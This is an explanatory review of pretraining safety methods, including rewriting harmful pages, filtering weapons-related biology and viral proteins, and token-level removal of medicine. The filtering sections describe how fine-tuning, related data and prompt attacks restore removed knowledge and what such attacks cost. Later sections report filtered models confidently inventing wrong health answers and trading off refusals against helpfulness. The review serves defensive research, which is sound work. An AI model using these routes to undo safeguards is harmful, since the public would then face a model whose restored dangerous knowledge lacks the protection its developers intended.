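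Evidence on whether rewriting preserves facts is mixed. In the first study, the model trained with rewritten pages scored 33.0% on TriviaQA, below both the raw model and the one trained on safe pages alone. In the timing study, models trained with the rewritten pages and refusals from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for models that never had them. This test gave the models no worked examples, so those that had read question-and-answer dialogues may have scored higher because they had learned how to reply rather than because they knew more facts. Neither study tested the models on lynching or Nazism.

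The style could cause problems too. A model that learned about Nazism from lessons for 12-year-olds may serve a pupil well but give a historian a warning with every sentence. Because every sentence must be safe out of context, the rewriting model can hardly quote propaganda at length, although the finished model may need to recognise it. The worst pages instead become refusals and moral lessons, which teach a model to decline but may contain few of the original facts. However, Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no sign of extra refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

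Rewriting also takes far more computation than filtering. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating text takes about two. Writing 100 billion tokens with Llama's eight billion weights takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, not counting those needed to read the original pages. That is roughly a quarter of the 6.1 × 10²¹ needed to train a model with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation used for training. Rewriting would add a smaller share for a developer training a much larger model, because the rewriting model wouldn't have to be larger too.

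Rewriting also spreads one model's judgement through the whole corpus, and this harm is harder to measure. The rewriting model's mistakes become training data, like the trees in the Duluth example, whereas a filter's mistakes leave gaps. The model that detected self-harm in an article about sunglasses also determined what was sensitive about each page and why. Since a passing mention of politics or religion is enough for a 2, many of those judgements must have been about contested subjects. A censor might prefer rewriting to deletion, because a model trained on a false account of a massacre would repeat it confidently. People can compare individual rewritten pages with the originals, but they can't check 100 billion tokens by hand.

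Even flawless rewriting wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. In experiments with an artificial medical setting, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models can generalise from safe data to unsafe behaviour. Their own approach, Safety Reflection Pretraining, was better at preventing this than filtering or rewriting.

Rewriting is most useful when a page's attitude is the problem and its facts are worth keeping, as with much racist or violent text, and much less useful when the facts themselves are dangerous. If Llama followed its instructions and preserved the information in a method for growing a virus, the rewritten page would still contain the method, with a warning attached. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, which targets harm in general, probably needs additional measures for biological weapons and hacking.

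## Removing knowledge that could help make biological weapons

Rewriting a page doesn't remove its facts, so a developer who doesn't want a model to know how to make a biological weapon has to delete the text that explains it, along with enough of the surrounding science that the model can't work out the rest. Three teams published measurements of this kind of filtering between August 2025 and October 2026. Two removed weapons-related text from the training data of language models, and the third removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. In each case, filtering reduced the targeted knowledge and did little harm to other abilities. Two of the teams also tried to put the knowledge back, using similar amounts of computation, but one called its filter highly resistant to tampering while the other concluded that its filter wasn't durable.

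### How O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion contained a much larger share of scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles, because training often works better when a model finishes on high-quality material.

The researchers built a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document containing at least two of its terms, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter did the same for the web documents, but in the final stage it sent the flagged documents to the classifier, which cleared almost half of them. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

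The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Its precision must have been even lower on the web, because targets are rare there but made up more than a third of the test set. When the team ran the classifier over the flagged web documents with a threshold of 50%, it removed only 0.94% of the corpus. If that is close to the true share of target documents, only about one in nine of the web documents that the strong filter discarded was on target. The blocklist included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which often appear in ordinary medical writing.

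O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote about harmless subjects close to the dangerous ones. They didn't test whether the models could help someone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore showed three other models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, which left 868.

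They also made a harder fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer *a* as a continuation of the question:

score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × log *p*(*a* | question),

where *n* is the length of the answer. Dividing by *n* stops short answers from winning just because they are short. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, and guessing again scores 25%.

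| Training data | Multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in questions, neither filtered model did measurably better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the strongly filtered model still beat chance by 10.4 points, compared with 18.0 for the unfiltered model. Perhaps it knew enough general biology to rule out some of the options once it could compare them. When the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 harmless multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the gap between the models.

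The filters did little harm to general ability, considering how much harmless text they removed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and checking the final stage with the classifier recovered almost all of that. The weakly filtered model's average is higher than the unfiltered model's almost entirely because it scored seven points better on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Removing biology shouldn't cause that gain, so it probably reflects chance differences between training runs.

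The unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology. It scored 36.3% on the fill-in questions, only 11 points above guessing, while Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, scored 46.3%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once their model reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and used the rest of their budget to compare filters. Filtering would remove more knowledge from a more capable model, but such a model might also work out more from the science that remained.

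### How hard was it to put the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. They used about 24,000 papers that WMDP's makers had marked as containing the proxy knowledge, including papers that the test questions came from. This attack lasted 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text, and used about 305 million tokens over two passes. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models relearned the subject much more slowly, and the paper describes them as resisting the attack for up to 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues, who later studied protein models, describe the same result as recovery taking up to 10,000 steps. Filtering therefore slows relearning, but neither paper claims that it makes relearning impossible.

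The advantage of filtering is clearest in comparison with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activity on harmful material. Before any fine-tuning, an unfiltered model with circuit breaking did about as well on these tests as a filtered one. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, while the filtered models' scores didn't change after the same fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning had also undone most of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' models, but the filtered models here had learned much less harmful knowledge for it to expose.

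Filtering also helped against attacks that changed only the prompt, although circuit breaking worked better when the prompt contained 16 solved questions from the same subject. Another attack pushed the model's internal activity towards correct answers. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in questions, so the researchers suspect it improved the models' guessing rather than uncovering hidden knowledge. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks.

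O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by having Claude rewrite the removed papers with false facts and mixing the results into the last stage of training. They expected a model that had learned wrong biology to be harder to teach the right biology, but the attempt failed. The false papers slowed relearning only slightly on WMDP, the multiple-choice test, and often raised the filtered models' scores despite containing false facts. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary and so better at exploiting the test. If so, WMDP partly measures familiarity with how biologists write, and a drop in the score overstates the loss of usable knowledge.

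These were all base models that hadn't been trained to hold a conversation, so the experiment can't show how a filtered assistant would respond to someone who asked about a dangerous subject. The assistant might fail to notice that the question was dangerous, or make up a confident answer. It might also be useless to a doctor who needed to know about a rare infection. The multiple-choice tests show that filtering removed knowledge, but they weren't designed to measure whether the model still had enough judgement to use its remaining knowledge safely.

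### Anthropic's comparison of filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic with a broader target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers put more effort into choosing a classifier and tried six approaches.

The approach that needed the least compute searched for names from a list. Another learned which words and pairs of words were typical of harmful text. For a third, the researchers specialised one language model in weapons-related text, then compared how well it and an ordinary model predicted each document. If the specialised model predicted a document much better, the document probably resembled the harmful text. In the remaining approaches, a language model judged each document, either after fine-tuning on labelled examples or by following a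 written description of what counted as harmful.

Chen and colleagues compared most of these classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score is high only if both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written description, scored highest at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the small model did the first scan. The researchers then pretrained models on data filtered in three ways. One version of the filter used the small model alone, another added the list of names, and the last added Sonnet as a second step.

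Adding the names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Sonnet produced the most accurate classifier but the least effective filter, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to having tested the classifiers on artificial documents. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions written by a version of Claude without refusals, and the harmless ones were its answers to ordinary science questions. Real web pages look different, and a written description may be worse than labelled examples at identifying the harmful ones. A good score on a labelled test set therefore doesn't guarantee a useful filter, and developers may have to pretrain a model to find out whether a filter works.

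The small classifier on its own worked best. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. They describe this as a relative reduction of 33%. A drop of 2.9 points is only about 9% of 33.7, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, so they subtract that first:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

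The filtered model's margin over chance was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, knowing a share *k* of the answers gives it an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The unfiltered model's accuracy of 33.7% would then correspond to knowing 11.6% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% to knowing 7.7%. So the filter would have removed the answers to about four questions in every hundred.

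The effect is probably real, since 2.9 points is several times the stated uncertainty, but its size is less certain. If 0.4 points is the standard error of each score, the reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. The researchers also tried several thresholds and reported this one because it gave a good balance, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin on their multiple-choice questions and their weak filter removed 50%, which roughly agrees with this result.

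At that threshold, Anthropic's filter did not significantly harm the model's general knowledge, prose, programming or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. It also preserved the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which an overly strict filter would damage first. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the model had lost, and they listed this as future work.

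### Removing viral proteins from protein models

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. During training, the program hides some of the letters and the model predicts them from the others. The patterns it learns are useful for designing medicines, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and some have first removed viral data from the training data.

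Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested this precaution on ESM-2, a widely used design. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up about 4.8% of the dataset. Their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

The researchers tested how well the models filled in hidden amino acids and predicted both the effects of mutations and which parts of a folded protein touch each other. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins and changed little for other proteins, though the two largest models became slightly better at predicting which parts of non-viral proteins touch. The mutation score was how closely a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 0 means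 no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. In the model with 3 billion weights, filtering lowered this score for viral proteins by 0.124 on average.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised agreement for viral proteins by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with one. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a similar effect of size when filtering medical text. This is encouraging for developers of large models, since larger models could have been better at reconstructing the missing subject from the rest of the training data.

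However, the loss was very uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in filling in hidden amino acids. In the mutation test, they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so they had the most to lose there. A developer who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the filter had removed the model's knowledge of viruses in general, when it had changed very little for some families.

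Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost abilities almost completely. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to match the unfiltered model at filling in viral proteins. That is 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, fine-tuning the model with 650 million weights would cost about $15, and the one with 150 million weights less than $2. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but by much less than it improved them at viral ones.

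AISI describes the filter as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues add that costs might become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, so it is uncertain exactly how fast the cost rises.

### Why one filter seemed durable and the other did not

The attacks on filtering in *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study used about the same amount of computation. Yet *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, while the protein study presents it as something that anyone with 80 dollars and the right data can undo. The table compares the two attacks and estimates missing figures using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each training token.

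| | Text model | Largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | 315 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning attack | 305 million tokens | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens |
| Computation for the attack | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost of the attack | about $50 | $47 to $79 |

The 50 dollars is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of what O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost. Measured in tokens, the protein filter was harder to undo than the text filter. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues recorded when a model had fully caught up with the unfiltered one, while 305 million tokens was the length of the attack on the text models. But they don't suggest that filtering is much more durable for text than for proteins.

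The teams disagree mainly about how to judge the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with earlier safeguards, which a few hundred steps could remove, and by that standard 10,000 steps is a great improvement. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether needing this fine-tuning would stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues partly agree. They call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps already has the hardware and skill to run thousands.

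A better reason to expect text filters to last longer is that an attacker needs suitable data. Protein sequences are already sorted by virus in public databases, but nobody publishes an organized collection of texts on making weapons. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, even though they cover only harmless related subjects, and suggest that good data for a real attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Their own attack avoided this expense because they already had the papers. They didn't release the documents their filter had removed, which seems wise, since these would save an attacker much of the work.

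The strength of this argument depends on how much data an attacker needs and how good that data has to be, which O'Brien and colleagues say is poorly understood. The argument is also weaker for filtered material that came from the public web, because a patient reader can still find it there. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, which they think is reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other kinds of data.

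Harmless fine-tuning also had different effects across the experiments. Wikipedia articles did not restore any of the filtered knowledge in the text models. In the protein study, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for *non-viral* proteins closed 63% of the gap on viral mutations between it and the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same data, so the filter still made a difference. But the result suggests that permitted data from a related subject can restore part of an ability. Harmless biology texts would therefore have been a more demanding test for the text models than Wikipedia articles.

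A newer method makes relearning much slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained language models on text without medical papers, but interrupted the training at intervals to adjust the weights so that the models assigned the removed papers a lower probability. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers to see how quickly the models would learn the subject. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone. The method also worked better than unlearning after pretraining.

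If the same factor of 20 held for weapons-related text, which is only a guess, a 50-dollar attack would cost about 1,000 dollars. That still wouldn't deter a serious group. The amount of data needed could be a bigger obstacle. An attack that used 305 million tokens would need about six billion, far more than the papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack could supply without many repetitions. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were meant to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size.

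For now, filtering weapons-related text protects an open-weight model against casual users and against people who can write a jailbreak but can't train a model. It does much less against a skilled team with good data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous models or datasets. Their results offer some support for controlling access to data, because removing data on one group of viruses mostly affected the model's knowledge of that group, and knowledge of other groups didn't easily fill the gap.

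### Giving a filtered model the missing facts

A user can also supply the missing facts by pasting a document into the prompt. To see whether a filtered model could use such a document, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the removed subject. They asked for questions that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested each model twice, once closed-book and once open-book, with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

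The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read about the subject and pick out an answer, presumably because they had learned ordinary English and a good deal of general biology from the remaining data. But the test was easy, because the models were given the right abstract and it contained the answer. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could combine findings from a dozen papers, detect that one of them was wrong, or plan an experiment.

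Filtering is clearly a weaker safeguard against misuse when an assistant can search the web, as many now can, because the assistant could find some of the missing material itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the material is that easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, which then adds little. This is convincing for a simple fact but less so for a difficult paper, because a capable model can explain the paper to someone who would never have understood it alone.

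A model that has never read about a subject can still answer questions about it if someone gives it the relevant information first, so filtering doesn't have to deprive legitimate users of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company that keeps its model's weights private could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, store the missing knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when helping trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This is more flexible than leaving the knowledge in the weights and relying on the model to decide who should have it.

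A model facing a disguised description of a subject such as Nazism would first have to realise that it needed a briefing. The open-book test leaves out this harder step, because the researchers already knew which abstract each question required.

Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking resisted answering even when they were given an abstract that contained the answer. This makes them safer to give to a stranger but useless to the vaccine researcher, unless the company keeps a second version without circuit breaking. However, none of the defences held when the models were fine-tuned on the removed subject and then given the abstracts.

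### Why filtering might work for knowledge and not for behaviour

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments on offensive and unsafe text. A model trained with some 4chan posts became easier to make polite, and one trained on only the safest web pages complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Both teams concluded that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. If that were true of all harmful content, removing text about weapons should have made O'Brien and colleagues' models less safe.

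O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the conclusion holds only for propensities and not for knowledge, which is precise and comes from only a small part of the training data. They present this as speculation, and cite Lee and colleagues, who also suppressed specific abilities by training small models on filtered data.

Their main evidence about propensities is the attack on two of Maini and colleagues' models, in which a few examples of compliance in the prompt worked better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. In the open-book test, prompts restored knowledge too, but each abstract helped only with the questions it answered, whereas a few examples are enough to show a model how to comply with any request. An attacker who wants to restore a whole field of knowledge has to supply all of it, either in prompts or through hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning. The hypothesis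 may therefore be about how much information an attacker has to put back.

The evidence for this is indirect, since no team has removed both a body of knowledge and a propensity from otherwise identical models and compared the results. Maini and colleagues tested smaller models that had gone through safety training, and counted how often they complied with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues gave exams to models that had no safety training. These differences could explain some of the contrast. For instance, a filtered biology model might also comply more readily with dangerous requests but give worthless answers. An exam wouldn't reveal the increased compliance, and the model would still be fairly safe in practice.

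The hypothesis also assumes that knowledge is both precise and rare in the training data, but these properties don't have to go together. The boiling point of water is precise, yet it appears in so many places that a filter could hardly remove it. Some propensities may be rare, such as a habit of speech found only in one small online community, and a filter might remove those quite well. If rarity matters more, developers should check how widely something is spread across their data before deciding to filter it. If precision matters more, a rare propensity would survive filtering because the model could develop it from related behaviour. Researchers could test which matters more by removing a common fact, a rare fact, a common habit and a rare habit from the same corpus and trying to restore each one.

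If the hypothesis is right, a filter for all text about Nazism would remove the names, dates and codes about as effectively as a biology filter removes virology, but the model could still learn contempt for minorities from other text.

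## Removing medicine token by token

O'Brien and colleagues tested only base models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medicine from the training data of small models, turned the models into assistants and trained them to refuse health questions. The model trained with the most medicine removed refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. This counts against Wu's objection, which suggests that a model with no medical knowledge would be bad at learning to refuse such questions.

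Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, but they could learn enough medicine to do better than chance on exams. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on what those exams cover, so it includes symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They wanted the models to keep biology, the most closely related subject.

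### Filtering words instead of documents

The filters in the earlier experiments mostly deleted whole documents, but medical text also appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu and found at least one medical token (a word or piece of a word) in about 77% of its documents. A page about growing vegetables without soil, for example, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing.

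The document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves bits of medical text scattered through the corpus. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also discard more non-medical text, such as the page about vegetables.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the whole page, but the training program ignores its predictions of the medical tokens. If *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, the program reduces

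loss = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *m*ᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model never learns to produce "salmonella" after "illnesses such as", but it can still use the word as a clue to what follows, and may learn something about its meaning that way. Token removal prevents this by also replacing every medical token with a marker that means "hidden". The drawback is that the model has to learn from text full of holes.

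Both methods preserve knowledge of biology because they leave the rest of the page in the training data. A page about genetically modified crops may mention that they could produce a hepatitis vaccine. A document filter must keep or discard the whole page, while a token filter can hide the words about the vaccine and keep the crop science. Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens with each kind of filter and trained models with 521 million weights on what was left. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers.

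Labelling the tokens is the hard part, because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. They applied one to Gemma 2, a Google model, and had Claude models describe the features and pick out about 600 medical ones. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

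Running this over the full corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines one model that reads left to right with another that reads right to left, because the words after "virus" may show whether the page is about influenza or computers. The classifier disagreed with the original labels, which were themselves noisy, on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, which worked better in larger models but made every model somewhat worse in general.

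### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, starting from 61 million. To compare the filters, they took a model trained on filtered data with an amount of computation *C*₁ and measured its loss on medical papers. They then estimated *C*₂, the amount of computation with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

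slowdown = *C*₁ / *C*₂.

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, a slowdown of about 7,000 times. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times.

This may be easier to picture as a difference in model size. In these experiments, a model with twice as many weights also trained on twice as much text, so computation grew with the square of the model's size. Dividing the model's 1.8 billion weights by the square root of 7,000 gives about 22 million, so the model trained with token removal was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model of that size. The model trained with document filtering was about as good as an ordinary model with 330 million weights.

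The figure of 7,000 is rough. An unfiltered model with 22 million weights would be smaller than any in the main series, so the estimate probably depends on extending a curve past the models Rathi and Radford measured. Loss also exaggerates the effect. A model that has never had to predict the word "catheter" will give it a tiny probability, which raises the loss even if the model has learned something about catheters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss gives masking an unfair advantage, and they also tested the largest models on exam questions. On two sets of questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects.

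The slowdown also grew with model size. Loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, and on medical text that power was smaller for the filtered models, so they fell further behind as computation increased. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend after filtering out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, though its models had at most five billion weights, which is still small.

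Even with a 7,000-fold slowdown, an attacker may not need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with token removal needed almost nine times as much text as the one trained with document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi, who compared both filters with their own method, found a smaller advantage for token removal in models with about a billion weights. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions, and how much medical text the model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one.

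| Filter | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions | Text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 100,000 tokens |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 230,000 tokens |

Token removal raised the loss on both medical and biology text more than twice as much as document filtering did. With either filter, the harm to biology was about a third of the harm to medicine, so token removal looks less selective here than Rathi and Radford found. The comparison is not quite fair, because a document filter strict enough to match token removal's 3.04 increase in medical loss might have harmed biology far more. A developer should still expect some harm to the neighbouring subject.

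Both models also caught up after very little text. Even 230,000 tokens is perhaps a few dozen medical papers. Some of what the models learned was probably the style of medical writing, so matching the unfiltered model's loss doesn't prove that they recovered its medical knowledge.

### How the filtered models answered health questions

Before teaching the models to refuse anything, Rathi and Radford trained the largest ones on ordinary conversations and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, fluent and factually correct. The February 2026 version of their paper gives two sets of figures for token filtering. In the main text, the filtered model's answers were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and relevant and fluent a quarter as often. In a caption, correctness fell by a factor of up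 to 20, and relevance and fluency fell by a factor of three. Document filtering had a milder effect.

The sample answers are more informative than the scores. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking replied that "bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute". The one trained with token removal called botulism a problem of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models took "cold" to mean low temperature, and the one trained with document filtering said that Covid occurs below 70°F.

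The filtered models answered all five sample questions with confident advice in the usual style of an assistant, replacing the missing facts with details that seemed to fit. None of the answers acknowledged that information was missing. A more capable model might be better at recognizing such gaps, but its invented answers would also sound more plausible. A developer who filters out a subject therefore can't rely on the model to decline questions about it, and has to train the model how to respond.

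### Teaching the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then tested whether such a model can learn to refuse new health questions while still helping with everything else. They fine-tuned each of the largest models on health questions paired with one-sentence refusals, and on requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, paired with normal answers. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds and had Claude identify the refusals.

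| Training data | New health questions | New everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice as many refusals as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer refusals than the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more refusals than for everyday requests | Many refusals |

The token removal result is the best evidence in this field against the simple form of Wu's objection. The filtered model could produce almost no true statements about medicine, yet it learned to decline medical questions better than a model with medical knowledge. Filtering and refusal training would also reinforce each other, since anyone who got past the refusal would mostly get nonsense.

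The unfiltered model wasn't a strong baseline, however. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the questions. Commercial assistants go through much more refusal training, and with enough of it the unfiltered model might have refused as often as the filtered one. Rathi and Radford also didn't report whether the refusals survived jailbreaks or further fine-tuning.

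Document filtering failed partly because of the form of the refusal. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to answer health questions with a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal again produced many more refusals than no filtering, and loss masking about as many. This time the model trained with document filtering refused only slightly fewer health questions, and it refused few everyday requests. It could evidently distinguish the two to some degree, so its poor result with written refusals doesn't prove that document filtering makes a model impossible to control.

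### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Longpre et al. and Li et al. found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict this, because the tasks differ. An insult is usually made of words that also appear often in harmless text, so recognising it takes some understanding of how people use them. With token removal, words such as "thrombus" almost never appear in training, so the model only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions.

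This explains why removal worked better than masking, since a model trained with masking still processes the medical words as context, so they are more familiar to it. It may also help explain the trouble with document filtering. The model trained on filtered documents had seen medical words in passing on pages the filter kept, so they weren't clearly unfamiliar, but it hadn't learned the subject well.

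Rathi and Radford checked their account with linear probes. The probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. The researchers then trained probes to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. These probes did much worse on the models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model.

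This fits the explanation well, though they ran the second test only on models with 61 million weights, about a thirtieth the size of those in the refusal experiment. Larger filtered models might be better at telling branches of medicine apart, just as they were better at detecting medicine in general. A more direct check would be to ask the model about something else it has never read about, such as an obscure board game with its own vocabulary. If it refuses, it has learned to refuse whatever is unfamiliar rather than medicine in particular.

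### When a refusal is the wrong response

A developer who has removed weapons-related biology may be happy with a model that refuses everything on the subject, but in medicine that would often be a bad outcome. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product needs to know immediately what to do, and someone planning to poison a relative may ask about the same product in much the same words. A good assistant helps the parent and refuses the poisoner, but a model that has only learned to spot unfamiliar words has no basis for treating them differently.

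Instead of a bare refusal, the developer could train the model to meet every medical question with advice to call a doctor or an emergency line. That would serve the parent fairly well, but the model would still give the same response to every medical question. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects, but say filtering is enough if the model only needs to refuse questions it can't answer.

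A model trained with everything about Nazism filtered out would be in the same position. If a pupil asked why people supported Hitler and a sympathiser asked for a speech in the style of Goebbels, both would be using names the model had never seen. It could learn to refuse both requests, but it couldn't learn to teach the pupil and refuse the sympathiser without knowing what the names refer to. In *Filtering vs finetuning*, Wu wanted a model to respond to a racist thesis by arguing against it, and the refusal experiment doesn't test whether a filtered model could do that.

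Disguised requests would be even harder to refuse. The flattering description of Nazism that never names it contains no unfamiliar words, so it probably wouldn't trigger a refusal that depends on unfamiliarity. Something similar could happen in medicine if a user described symptoms in everyday language, as the filtered models' confusion over the word "cold" suggests. Rathi and Radford could test this with their existing questions by checking whether the model refuses less often when a health question contains no medical terms.

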